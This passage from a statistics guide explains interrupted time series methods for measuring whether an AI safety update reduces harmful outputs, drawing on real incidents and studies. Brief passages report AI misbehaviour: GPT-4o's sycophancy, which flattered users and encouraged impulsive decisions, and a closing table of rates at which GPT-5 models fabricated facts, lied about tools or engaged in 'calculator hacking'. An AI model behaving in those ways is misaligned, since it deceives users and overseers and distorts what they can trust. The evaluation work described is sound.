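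It is unclear whether these changes favored the interventions. Results that supported an intervention were about as likely as others to be reported with full figures (odds ratio 1.06, 95% interval 0.74 to 1.53), and only 23% of all published results were favorable. But this test covers only published results, so we can't tell from it whether the missing outcomes were unfavorable.

Nguyen, Korevaar and colleagues (2026), in *Discrepancies in reporting of study design and analysis methods*, compared 20 features of design and analysis in the same 44 studies. They counted a discrepancy as potentially important if it could have altered the results or the conclusion:

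| Feature | Studies with a potentially important discrepancy |
|---|---|
| Number of points in each period | 45% |
| Rules for which data to include | 43% |
| Total length of the series | 39% |
| Measure of the effect, such as level or slope change | 25% |
| Statistical method | 23% |

None of the 19 studies that made important changes to their inclusion rules explained why, and neither did 13 of the 17 that changed the length of the series. In 77% of studies, the protocol, the report or both had no information on how the researchers would adjust for autocorrelation. These omissions let researchers make choices that can decide the result, as the start date did in Lopez Bernal, Soumerai and Gasparrini's English study.

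The typical study may be worse, since most researchers never publish a protocol. Those who do may not finish the study, since 76 of the 120 protocols that met the search criteria had no matching report of results. A company evaluating its own product has more reason than most researchers to leave an unwelcome result unpublished. It can make that harder to do by filing the protocol with an outside registry before the analysis begins.

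Some changes to a plan are unavoidable. If a logging failure destroys the hypothetical developer's data for the last week of the study, the analysis has to end on day 113 instead of day 120. If the developer has the data but decides that an election made that week unrepresentative, it should report the estimate with and without that week and explain why it changed the plan.

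## Telling the update apart from other releases around the same date

A protocol can fix the date of the analysis, but it can't stop other teams from releasing something on the same day. Suppose the invented developer's safety update goes live on day 61 together with a new interface. The regression then needs a column for each change:

log E(Y) = log N + b₀ + b₁ × day + b₂ × update + b₄ × interface

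Both columns are 0 for the first 60 days and 1 for the next 60, so they are identical. The data determine only the sum of b₂ and b₄, which is −0.288. The update may have cut the rate by 25% while the interface did nothing, or the interface may have caused the whole cut. The update could also have cut the rate by 40% while the interface raised it by 25%, since 0.60 × 1.25 is 0.75. Most software drops one of the columns and reports the whole −0.288 as the coefficient of the other. Waiting longer doesn't help, because each new day adds a 1 to both columns.

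If the releases are a few days apart, the columns differ on the days in between. The table shows what the developer could learn if both releases cause an immediate, lasting jump and the counts vary independently:

| Days from the update to the next release | 95% interval for the update's rate ratio |
|---|---|
| 0 | No estimate possible |
| 1 | 0.56 to 1.01 |
| 3 | 0.63 to 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.67 to 0.84 |

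If the two releases are ten days apart, including a separate variable for the second release in the regression barely reduces the precision of the safety update's estimated effect. Leaving that variable out would bias the estimate. For example, if the safety update cut the rate of harmful outputs by 25% and the second release cut it by a further 20%, the analyst would wrongly credit the safety update with a 32% reduction.

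The good result at ten days depends on the assumed shapes. If each release can also change the slope, only those ten days show the trend under the update alone, and the estimate of its effect on day 120 could be wrong by a factor of six in either direction. The developer would learn that the update worked at first but not whether the benefit lasted.

The effects of two releases on the same day can be separated if the releases reach different users. Suppose a safety update covers both the developer's app and its API, which other companies' software uses to access the model, while a new interface released that day appears only in the app. If the rate of harmful outputs falls by 25% in the API and 40% in the app, the rate ratio for the interface is 0.60 / 0.75, or 0.80, a 20% reduction. This assumes that the update works equally well in both places. A holdback group of app users who get the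 new interface but not the update would avoid that assumption.

### Overlapping changes at OpenAI and Anthropic

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 to Friday 25 April | The new version reaches all users |
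| Late on Sunday 27 April | OpenAI edits the system prompt to reduce the problem |
| Monday 28 April | A return to the old version begins and takes about 24 hours |

Everyone had the new version with its original prompt for only two full days, a Saturday and a Sunday. An analyst with daily counts could confuse the effect of the release with an ordinary weekend effect. The two remedies came within hours of each other, so daily counts could not separate their effects, although hourly counts might.

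The update also combined several changes, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to memory, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the sycophancy. Analysts cannot use production logs to estimate how much each change contributed, because OpenAI released them all in one model.

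The rollback provides evidence about the bundle as a whole. If the rate of a harm rises when a version is released and falls when it is withdrawn four days later, an outside event is an unlikely explanation. But the weeks after the rollback may not match the weeks before the release, because OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also announced changes to training, system prompts and guardrails.

Anthropic had a different kind of overlap a few months later, when three infrastructure faults intermittently made Claude's responses worse. According to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), the first fault, which sent some requests to the wrong servers, began on 5 August and initially affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Two more followed on 25 and 26 August, and after 29 August the share of requests affected by the first rose as high as 16%.

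If the first fault had doubled the harmful-output rate on the requests it affected, the overall rate would have risen by 0.8% at the start and by 16% at the fault's worst. An analyst would have dated the problem to the end of August, more than three weeks late, so a safety update released on 28 August would have looked like a failure.

Anthropic runs Claude on three companies' chips, and InfoQ (2025) quotes Anthropic's engineers as saying that each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms at different rates. This produced a "confusing mix of reports" with no obvious single cause. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company was still adding a model to its list of affected models on 12 September.

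It happened again the following spring, this time through deliberate changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and two related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes in 2026:

| Dates | Change | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Less reasoning by default | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| 26 March to 10 April | A bug repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
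| 16 to 20 April | A system prompt instruction to keep answers short | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

To users, the three changes together looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. A regression with a column for each change could separate the effects of the first two, because each was active for some days without the other. The third change, a new instruction, is harder to separate because it went live on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7. But people still using Opus 4.6 received the instruction without the new model, so an analyst could measure the instruction's effect alone from their logs.

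Anthropic measured that effect outside production by removing lines from the system prompt one at a time and rerunning its tests. On one test, both Opus models scored 3% lower with the instruction than without it. Anthropic had found no decline in weeks of testing before the release because it had used a narrower set of tests. A developer can test a bundled safety update the same way, by replaying logged conversations with one part of the update removed.

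### Keeping a change log

To include a column for every relevant release, the analyst needs a list of them. The developer should compile this change log before plotting the harmful-output rate, because it is easy to find a plausible cause for any dip after seeing it. It might contain entries like these:

| Type of change | Example entry | What people forget to record |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A new version answers all app users from day 61 | Customers who stay on the old version |
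| System prompt | A paragraph on self-harm from day 71 | Edits of a single line |
| Filter | A lower threshold for blocking from day 80 | Automatic retraining |
| Routing | Long conversations go to a larger model from day 85 | Changes of chip or server |
| Interface | The retry button moves on day 90 | Experiments on a few users |
| Pricing | Free users get 20 messages a day instead of 10 from day 95 | Differences between countries |
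| Outside event | A jailbreak spreads on a forum on day 52 | The days before staff noticed it |

The record of each change should include the date it first reached users, the date it reached everyone it was meant for, the date of any reversal, and the products and countries affected. If the logs record the versions of the model, prompt and filter used for every turn, the analyst can represent each change by the share of turns it applied to each day, as for a staged rollout.

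The log will miss faults that nobody has found yet. The developer should add them when they are discovered and mark them as late additions, so that readers can see which explanations came after the results. Outside researchers have much less information. OpenAI admits that it did not announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes contained too little detail.

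### Sudden shifts with no documented cause

An outsider's change log can be incomplete. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* reports sudden shifts in models' answers on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October 2024. The October shift came from the switch to a newer GPT-4o and appeared only in that model's answers, but the two September shifts have no documented cause.

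The shift on 3 September affected several models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, but not Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. Two competitors are unlikely to have changed several models on the same day, so a change in the researchers' own software would explain the shift more easily. Cen and colleagues don't propose this, but it is plausible because they queried fixed, dated versions of at least two of Anthropic's models, and the version of a Perplexity model in their study also changed on 3 September. A developer's change log should therefore include changes to its logging and grading.

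The shifts were mild. Before 3 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically declined to predict how men and women would vote, explaining that accurate predictions were impossible. Afterward it gave much the same refusal but apologized first. Such a change would not make an answer more or less harmful, but it could change the labels from a grader that responds to apologetic wording.

### Updates that follow a spike in harm

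The effect of an update is hardest to separate from outside events when those events prompted the update, because a spike in harmful outputs that leads to an update might have faded without it.

Suppose the rate of harmful outputs jumps from 40 to 60 per 100,000 turns for five days, then falls to 30 after the developer releases the update. The rate ratio is 0.75 if the spike would have passed without the update (a counterfactual rate of 40), or 0.50 if it would have continued (a counterfactual rate of 60). The regression cannot determine which is right, but older logs may help.

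The developer writes down the rule that led to the update, such as five days at least 40% above the trend. It then searches the old logs for every time the rate met that rule and no update followed. If the rate fell from 60 to 40 on average after those spikes, it would probably have fallen by a third this time even without the update. Dividing the observed ratio of 0.50 by the expected ratio of 0.67 gives an estimated ratio of 0.75 for the update.

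The uncertainty depends on how much the falls after earlier spikes varied. With ten earlier spikes and falls that typically varied by 10%, the interval for the update's rate ratio would be about 0.61 to 0.92, even ignoring chance variation in the new counts. If the falls varied by 30%, it would be 0.40 to 1.39. The comparison also fails if the earlier spikes ended because the developer blocked the accounts responsible.

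A simpler check is to leave the five spike days out of the regression, which raises the standard error of the level change only from 0.056 to about 0.061. This gives the right answer if the spike would have ended by the release date. If the spike would have lasted without the update, leaving it out understates the update's benefit, so the developer should report the estimates with and without those days. Hourly counts can also show whether the rate had begun to fall before the release.

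Knowing the cause of a spike can settle whether it would have faded on its own. OpenAI rolled back its sycophantic model after a wave of complaints. The model was still running until then, so the problem was unlikely to fade without the rollback.

### Modeling an earlier release

A release before the update can distort the trend that the counterfactual depends on. Suppose a new feature permanently raises the invented rate by 20% on day 31. An analyst who ignores it will estimate a shallower decline before the update and report a reduction of about 28% instead of 25%. Adding a column that switches from 0 to 1 on day 31 corrects the estimate and barely changes its standard error.

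This works if the feature's effect really was an immediate, lasting jump. *Interrupted Time Series Analysis Of Count Data With Nuisance Interruptions*, a July 2026 paper by Benjamin Stockton and colleagues, offers a method for cases where the analyst does not know the shape. It uses Bayesian stacking, which combines several models:

1. Fit one model for each plausible shape of the earlier effect, such as a jump, a change in slope, a delayed jump or a spike that fades.
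2. Test how well each model predicts later parts of the pre-update series from earlier parts.
3. Find the weights, adding up to one, that give the best combined predictions.
4. Use the weighted combination to forecast the counterfactual after the update.

Stockton and colleagues applied this to the Texas abortion ban of 2021, which followed the start of the COVID-19 pandemic by about a year and a half. They combined 14 possible shapes for the pandemic's effect with seven sets of other predictors, making 98 models. Their estimates from four versions of the analysis ranged from 35,000 to 43,000 additional recorded pregnancies by June 2023. But the interval from one version ran from 55,000 fewer to 152,000 more, so they called the evidence for an increase weak.

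They also simulated series of 39 points, with the earlier event at point 20 and the intervention at point 30. The table shows how often the 95% intervals contained the true total effect in 12 different settings:

| Method | Lowest and highest coverage |
|---|---|
| Stacking | 36% to nearly 100% |
| One model with a jump and a slope change for the earlier event | 0% to 70% |
| No adjustment for the earlier event | 0% to 95% |
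| CausalImpact | Under 1% to 100% |

Stacking had at least 88% coverage in 11 of the settings. It failed in one setting where the earlier event had a weak, wavy effect that matched none of the candidate shapes. The single model did badly even when the earlier event caused a simple jump, probably because it had to estimate a new slope from ten points and project it forward.

The method cannot help with a release on the same day as the update, and the researchers limit it to earlier events. It is also unsuited to later releases because its weights depend on data from before the update.

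### Adding a control series

A control series can deal with a release on the same day if that release affects both series and the update affects only one. The analyst puts both series into one regression, with "treated" equal to 1 for the series that received the update and 0 for the control:

log E(Y) = log N + b₀ + b₁ × day + b₂ × update + b₃ × days since update + treated × (c₀ + c₁ × day + c₂ × update + c₃ × days since update)

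In this equation "update" switches to 1 on day 61 in both series. The coefficients b₂ and b₃ are the changes in the control series, so the treated series has a level change of b₂ + c₂ and a slope change of b₃ + c₃. Subtracting one series from the other leaves:

c₂ = level change in the treated series − level change in the control series

c₃ = slope change in the treated series − slope change in the control series

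Suppose the new interface lowers the rate by 10% in both series on day 61. The treated rate falls from 40 to 27 and the control rate from 20 to 18. In logarithms, c₂ is −0.393 − (−0.105), or −0.288, which gives the correct rate ratio of 0.75. The control can have a different rate from the treated series because only its proportional change matters.

Subtracting the control adds its random variation to the estimate. The interval widens from 0.67–0.84 to 0.64–0.88 if the control has as many harmful outputs as the treated series, and to 0.59–0.96 if it has a quarter as many. Fluctuations that affect both series equally cancel out, so with real logs the subtraction may restore some of the lost precision.

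The control fails if the other release affects the two series differently. If the interface had lowered the treated rate by 10% and left the control unchanged, the developer would report a reduction of about 33% instead of 25%. The control also fails if the update reaches it, for example because a customer using the old version through the API copies the new system prompt. Matching trends before the update are reassuring, but they do not show that both series would respond to the new interface the same way.

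In Anthropic's 2026 case, the API would have been a natural control because none of the three changes affected it. If quality had fallen on the API too, the engineers would have had reason to suspect the models or the servers.

Cen and colleagues included control questions in their questionnaire. Besides the campaign, they asked about the general voting process, where the correct answers should stay the same throughout, and included 32 mathematics, medical and general knowledge questions unrelated to the election. A change in the whole model should affect answers to all of these, while a new election safeguard should affect only the political ones. The shift on 3 September was prominent in answers to prediction and exit poll questions but not in answers about the election process.

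A control may also look steady because the measurement is too crude to detect a change. In the study, the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with internet access seemed unaffected by the shifts in the ordinary version. The researchers traced this to their limit on answer length, which cut off many responses while the model was still restating the question.

### Harms the update did not target

If the update reaches every user, the developer can use another category of harm as the control. Suppose 24 of the 40 harmful outputs per 100,000 turns are instructions for violence and 16 are abusive answers. The update targets only the instructions and cuts them to 14, which lowers the total to 30. Abusive answers stay at 16, so anything else that happened on day 61 probably had little effect on harmful outputs in general.

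If the new interface also lowers every category by 10%, the instructions fall to 12.6 and the abusive answers to 14.4. Dividing the ratio for the instructions, 0.525, by the ratio for the abusive answers, 0.90, gives 0.58, the update's true effect on the instructions. Both categories come from the same users and the same logs, so comparing them avoids many of the differences that affect comparisons between countries or products.

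But a safety update can make a model more cautious in general. If the update caused the 10% fall in abusive answers, the rates would be the same as if the interface had caused it, and the developer would wrongly credit the interface with part of the improvement. The opposite error can occur if users who cannot get instructions for violence start provoking the model into abuse instead. This raises the control rate and exaggerates the update's effect. The grader can also exaggerate it by moving borderline answers from the violence category to the abuse category.

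The developer should choose the control category before the release and test on prepared prompts whether the update changes it. Using several untargeted categories also helps, because if they all fall by a similar amount, a general cause is likely, though that cause may still be the update.

### False-date tests

Even with a control, an analyst may underestimate how often the harmful-output rate changes abruptly for no known reason. False-date tests measure this by repeating the analysis on dates with no update. If these tests often show a 25% fall, a 25% fall on the release date is weak evidence that the update reduced harmful outputs.

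The test should use only data from before the real update, because the real drop would otherwise distort the estimates for the false dates. In the invented series, if the analyst kept all 120 days, a false date on day 31 would show a rise of about 6%, because a single trend line cannot fit the drop on day 61.

The spread of the estimates at false dates can be used to check the reported standard error. Suppose the regression gives the real update a log rate ratio of −0.288 with a standard error of 0.056, but the estimates at false dates have a standard deviation of 0.11. The larger figure is more realistic because it reflects autocorrelation, curved trends and unrecorded releases. Using it widens the interval for the rate ratio from 0.67–0.84 to about 0.60–0.93. If the estimates at false dates also average −0.05 instead of zero, the method tends to show improvements that did not happen. Subtracting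 that average changes the estimated rate ratio from 0.75 to 0.79.

The developer can also rank the estimate for the real date among the estimates for the false dates. If the estimated fall is larger at the real date than at each of 19 false dates, the chance of that happening by luck is 1 in 20. This assumes that the real date is otherwise typical. If the update followed a spike, that assumption is wrong, and the developer should choose false dates that also follow spikes.

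Nineteen false dates, with 60 days on each side and no overlap, would require more than six years of logs. Overlapping windows produce more estimates, but neighboring estimates are nearly the same, so they add little information. With 14 days on each side, 19 separate windows fit into about a year and a half. The developer must then analyze the real update with the same short windows, which gives a standard error of about 0.12 even if the counts are independent.

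A false-date test can exclude or include the dates of other releases, depending on the question. Excluding them shows how much the series moves by itself. Including them shows how large a jump an ordinary release can produce, which matters if the change log may be incomplete. Either way, the test cannot rule out that another release on the day of the update caused the change.

*Did ChatGPT or Copilot use alter the style of internet news headlines?* (Brogly and McElroy, 2025) shows how much these tests can change a conclusion. Brogly and McElroy measured 175 language features, such as pronoun frequency, in 451 million headlines and links from news sites between September 2016 and June 2023. They then tested whether the trend in each feature changed after the release of ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot.

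The trend changed significantly for 91 features. But it also changed after the dates of earlier models, including GPT-3, which few people used, and Gopher, which DeepMind announced in December 2021 without giving the public access. These models could hardly have changed headlines worldwide, so Brogly and McElroy discarded all 91 features. Another 44 showed no lasting change, and 13 changed after ChatGPT or Copilot and passed the comparison with earlier dates.

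The large number of false effects is unsurprising, because the researchers used ordinary regression without correcting for autocorrelation. Straight lines fitted to almost seven years of slowly changing language will also show a bend at nearly any date. Even the 13 remaining features are weak evidence, because with a 5% threshold about nine of 175 features would appear to change at any single date by chance, and the researchers tested two dates.

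Discarding every feature that changed significantly at a false date may also have removed real effects. If a feature's trend changed slightly in 2020 and ten times as much after ChatGPT, both changes could be significant. It is better to compare their sizes, as Hubarava and Ineichen did in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (October 2026). They studied 638,937 scientific preprints, papers posted before peer review, in artificial intelligence, biology, statistics and medicine. They placed a break in their monthly series of abstracts at November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and repeated the analysis with false breaks each January from 2018 to 2021.

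These are some of the estimated slope changes per year, in standard deviations of the feature before the break:

| Feature and field | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "across", artificial intelligence | 2.98 | 3.65 | 4.19 | 4.80 | 6.10 |
| Em-dashes, artificial intelligence | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 1.18 | 2.35 |
| Syllables per word, statistics | 2.23 | 2.71 | 2.92 | 3.20 | 2.75 |

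The real date had the largest slope change in 19 of 20 comparisons, with the exception in the last row. The real estimate is twice the largest false one for em-dashes, but only 27% larger for "across". Hubarava and Ineichen conclude that scientific writing was already changing and that the change was generally larger around ChatGPT's release, but they do not claim that ChatGPT caused the larger change.

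The 19 out of 20 result is weaker evidence than it looks. With four false dates, the real date would rank first a fifth of the time by chance, and the medical papers had only one false date because their series starts in 2019. The 20 comparisons are not independent, since several features come from the same abstracts. The researchers also picked the features with the largest average effects at the real date, which favors that date in any ranking. Most of the false-date estimates grow steadily as the date approaches November 2022, as they would if those regressions included the months after ChatGPT's release. The study does not mention leaving those months out.

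## Changes in who uses the model and what they ask

Suppose a model has paying users and free users. Harmful outputs make up 20 of every 100,000 turns from paying users and 120 of every 100,000 from free users. Free users send 20% of all turns. On the day of a safety update, a school holiday begins and a large company signs up, so free users' share drops to 10%. The overall rate falls from 40 to 30:

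before: 0.80 × 20 + 0.20 × 120 = 40

after: 0.90 × 20 + 0.10 × 120 = 30

The model gives the same answers as before, but the rate has fallen by 25%. With the invented developer's traffic, the daily counts also match those of a real 25% reduction:

| | Turns before | Harmful outputs before | Turns after | Harmful outputs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying users | 80,000 | 16 | 135,000 | 27 |
| Free users | 20,000 | 24 | 15,000 | 18 |
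| Everyone | 100,000 | 40 | 150,000 | 45 |

The offset does not correct for this change in the traffic mix, so a segmented regression would estimate a rate ratio of 0.75. If free users' share had instead fallen steadily from 25% to 15.5% over the 120 days, the rate would have declined by about 0.2% a day, and the regression would have correctly modeled the decline as an existing trend.

Waken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilevel non-linear interrupted time series analysis*, list a stable mix among the assumptions of the design. Researchers often check this assumption with a significance test. *The Free Caesareans Policy in Low-Income Settings*, a study from Mali, compared the ages of women who had caesareans before and after the operation became free, and found no clear difference (p = 0.293). Such a test is less useful for a developer with 100,000 turns a day. A rise in free users'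 share from 20% to 20.5% would be statistically significant with one day of data on each side of the update, but would raise the rate by only 0.5 per 100,000. The developer should calculate how much each shift would change the rate.

### Holding the traffic mix constant

The simplest remedy is to run a separate interrupted time series for each group. In the example, both groups would have a rate ratio of about 1, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.86 to 1.17. These intervals are wider than the one for all traffic because each group has fewer harmful outputs, and they get wider as the developer splits the traffic into more groups.

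Waken and colleagues fit all the subgroups in one model, which pulls each subgroup's estimate toward the overall effect unless there is clear evidence that the subgroup differs. They tested it on simulated data with nine subgroups and 60 time points. When the effects were strongest, the joint model detected 73% to 79% of the true differences between subgroups, compared with 40% to 43% for separate models. It also produced false differences in about 3% to 4% of comparisons, while the separate models produced almost none.

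Another remedy is standardization, which calculates what each day's rate would have been with a fixed traffic mix:

standardized rate = sum over groups of (fixed share × that group's rate on the day)

With free users fixed at 20%, the standardized rate after the update is 0.80 × 20 + 0.20 × 120 = 40, so the false improvement disappears. If the update had cut both groups' rates by 25%, to 15 and 90, the unadjusted rate would have fallen by 44%, to 22.5. The standardized rate would have fallen to 30, which gives the correct ratio of 0.75. The analyst then fits the usual regression to the standardized series.

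*Using Simulation to Analyze Interrupted Time Series Designs* (2020) applies this to a court reform in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina. The outcome was the share of cases in which the court set bail. Misdemeanors were becoming rarer, so felonies made up a growing share of cases. The researchers reweighted every month to match the mix of cases after the reform (33% felonies, 54% misdemeanors and 13% traffic offenses), and the estimated effect barely changed. They warn that the method corrects only for recorded differences. If the remaining misdemeanors had become more serious, the adjusted series would still have been misleading. Similarly, if the most abusive free users left, the rate of harmful outputs among free users would fall even though the model had not changed.

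The choice of fixed mix changes the estimate if the update works better for some groups. Suppose it halves the free users' rate and does nothing for paying users. The rate ratio would be 0.70 with the old mix and 0.80 with the new one. The old mix shows how much the update would have helped the earlier users, and the new mix shows how much it helps the current ones. The developer should choose one in the protocol.

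Standardization also adds noise when a group nearly disappears. In the example, standardizing raises the chance error in the daily rate after the update only from 15% to 16%. But if free users fell to 1% of traffic, they would produce about two harmful outputs a day, and standardizing to the old mix would multiply the random variation in that small number, raising the daily error to about 45%.

The analyst can instead put the groups into one regression, with a row for each group on each day:

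log E(Y) = log N + a(group) + b₁ × day + b₂ × update

Here Y is the group's number of harmful outputs, N is its number of graded turns, and a(group) is its starting level. In the example, b₂ is zero on average, with a standard error of 0.056, the same as in the original regression. The same news events and jailbreaks affect all the groups, so the standard errors should allow for correlation between rows from the same day.

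A simpler version keeps one row per day and adds a column for free users' share. That works only if the share varies within each period, not just on the day of the update.

With many variables, most combinations of plan, country, language and topic contain no harmful outputs on a given day. Stelzer, Graf and colleagues (2022) handled a similar problem in German insurance records in *Assessing the effect of a regional integrated care model over ten years*. They fitted a logistic regression to everyone, then used it to predict the outcome for each person in a fixed reference sample as if that person had lived in a given region and year. They then averaged the predictions. A developer could do the same with a fixed sample of turns, using each date in the study in place of region and year.

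### Variables that the update changes

The developer should not adjust for anything the update changes. Suppose risky requests make up 5% of turns and 800 of every 100,000 risky requests lead to harm, for an overall rate of 40 per 100,000 turns. The update makes the model's answers slightly safer, which lowers the 800 to 750. It also leads some people to stop asking, which lowers risky requests to 4% of turns. The overall rate falls to 30. If the analyst holds risky requests at 5%, the standardized rate is 37.5 and the rate ratio is 0.94 instead of 0.75, so the adjustment removes most of the benefit from the estimate.

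*A formal approach to variable selection in difference-in-differences* (2026) calls the adjusted figure in such a case the direct effect, which leaves out whatever the treatment achieves by changing the variable. Other variables that a safety update may change include conversation length, retries, refusals and whether a user is still active. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook, explains why comparing only the people who remain can mislead. A treatment that saves the frailest patients may make its survivors look less healthy than the control group's survivors.

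Not adjusting for a change in risky requests can also be wrong. If they fell partly because of a school holiday, an estimate based on the unadjusted rate would include the holiday's effect as well as the update's. *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"* (2026) shows that neither adjusting for a variable nor leaving it out is easy to justify when the variable both responds to the treatment and affects the outcome.

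Analysts can adjust for values recorded before the treatment could change them. Stelzer and colleagues adjusted for how ill each patient was on entering the study, because the care program might have affected later measurements by making patients healthier or leading doctors to record more illnesses. A developer can group accounts by the plan, country and sign-up date recorded before day 1. Accounts created later need their own group.

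Grouping accounts by their past harmful outputs is riskier. Some of the accounts with the highest rates of harmful outputs in any month are only temporarily high, so their rates will fall the next month even without the update. A developer that needs such a group should choose the accounts from logs that end well before the study begins.

### When harm-seeking users leave

An update may drive away the people who were trying to provoke the model. Suppose these people send 20,000 of the 100,000 daily turns, with a rate of 120 per 100,000, and everyone else has a rate of 20. The update adds tiresome warnings without making the answers any safer, and the provokers' traffic halves:

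| Measure | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs a day | 40 | 28 | 30% |
| Harmful outputs per 100,000 turns | 40 | 31 | 22% |
| Rate with the old traffic mix | 40 | 40 | None |

The last row is the right one if the developer wants to know whether the model answers the same people more safely, because the departures are then an artifact. If the developer wants to know whether the update reduced the harm its product causes, the first row is more useful, since the departures are part of that effect. The developer's logs can't show whether there is less harm in the world, because they don't record where those people went.

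Reddit's "Great Ban" of 2020, which closed many toxic communities at once, changed both who used the site and how they behaved. *The Great Ban* (2024) followed 17,000 affected users through 16 million comments over 14 months. After the ban, 15.6% of them left Reddit, and those who stayed became 6.6% less toxic on average. A later analysis, *Investigating the heterogenous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (2024), estimates the drop in toxicity at 4.1%. If the users who left had posted as much toxic content as the average user, their departure removed more of it than the change in the remaining users' behavior did. Despite the lower average, about 5% of users became over 70% more toxic.

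Departures count as an effect of the update only if the update caused them. The developer can run an interrupted time series on traffic from users who provoke harmful outputs to see whether it dropped at the release. A holdback, which keeps some accounts on the old version, gives better evidence. The developer divides each group's harmful outputs by the number of accounts originally assigned to it, including those that have since left, and compares the two rates. The difference includes the benefit of departures the update caused but excludes departures that would have happened anyway.

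### Splitting a change into two parts

In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a formula that splits the difference between two rates into a part due to the mix and a part due to the groups' own rates. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) sets out the symmetric version:

change = sum of (change in share × average rate) + sum of (change in rate × average share)

Each average is taken over the two periods. When the update cuts both rates by 25% and free users' share halves, the overall rate falls by 17.5, from 40 to 22.5. The mix part is 0.10 × 17.5 − 0.10 × 105 = −8.75. The rate part is −5 × 0.85 − 30 × 0.15 = −8.75, so half of the apparent improvement comes from the change in users.

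A change in the mix of users or requests can also hide a change in the rates within each group. According to *Epidemiological shift in age distribution of dengue in Thailand, 2005–2024*, yearly cases rose by 24.58 per 100,000 people between 2005–2009 and 2020–2024. Higher risk within each age group would have added 43.91, but the population was aging and dengue is most common in children, so the change in age mix reduced the increase by 19.33.

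The split can be unreliable if it compares two short periods. *Eleven-Year Trends in Stillbirth, Neonatal and Infant Mortality and Birthweight-Specific Risk* examined deaths at a maternity center in Kazakhstan. When the researchers compared 2015 with 2025, changes in the mix of birthweights appeared to raise mortality by 0.45 per 1,000. When they pooled three years at each end, changes in the mix appeared to lower it by 0.91 per 1,000.

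Kitagawa's formula compares two averages, so its rate part includes any decline already under way before the update. A developer can use the formula to see how much the mix matters, but still needs to fit a regression to the standardized series to estimate the update's effect.

### Replaying the same conversations with both versions

Standardization depends on choosing the right groups. Replay avoids this because both versions of the model answer exactly the same requests:

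1. Draw a random sample of user turns from before the update and another from after it, using the same rule.
2. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen user message, and delete everything after it.
3. Restore both versions as users had them, with their system prompts, filters and tools.
4. Have each version write the next response to every conversation in both samples.
5. Grade all the responses with one frozen grader, in random order and without version names.

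Suppose again that free users' share halves and that the update halves their rate without affecting paying users. Replay would give these rates per 100,000 turns:

| | Requests from before | Requests from after |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 40 | 30 |
| New version | 28 | 24 |

The logs show only the fall from 40 to 24, a ratio of 0.60. Replaying the earlier requests through the new version gives 28, which splits that ratio into 0.70 (28 / 40) for the model and 0.86 (24 / 28) for the traffic. Running the old version on the later requests instead gives 0.75 for the traffic and 0.80 for the model. Both splits are correct, and the developer should report both. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) recommends a third comparison, on kinds of input that occur in both periods. That comparison leaves out requests with no earlier counterpart, such as those that use a new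 feature.

When harms are rare, replaying the same conversations through both versions requires a large number of conversations. If each version answers 500,000 conversations, a fall from 200 harmful outputs to 150 gives a rate ratio of 0.75, with a 95% interval of about 0.61 to 0.93. The interval is narrower if the same conversations tend to produce harmful outputs from both versions. The developer can also sample risky conversations more heavily and weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

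Replay leaves out users' reactions, and it also gives the new version a conversation that the old version partly wrote. If the old version had already agreed to a harmful request, the new one may keep complying, even though it would have refused the original request.

Tools also make replay difficult, because a replayed model shouldn't send real emails or move real money. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests its customer service agents before release. In these tests, tools that would change anything return invented responses, so the tests cannot show what the agents would do to the bank's systems.

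### OpenAI's replay of GPT-5 traffic

In a study published in July 2026, Williams and colleagues used replay to forecast how often new OpenAI models would misbehave in ChatGPT. In each test, the newer model answered conversations from its predecessor's traffic, and the researchers compared its rates of misbehavior with the real rates after release. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with the "Thinking" versions of four models:

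| Model | Dates of the sample | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August to 11 November 2025 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November to 9 December 2025 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 to 26 March 2026 | 700,000 |

The sample includes only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it excludes business accounts, the API and conversations with attached files. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. The researchers registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts before its release and revised them afterward, but before looking at the real rates.

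They tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. These are some of the results per 100,000 turns:

| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
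| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

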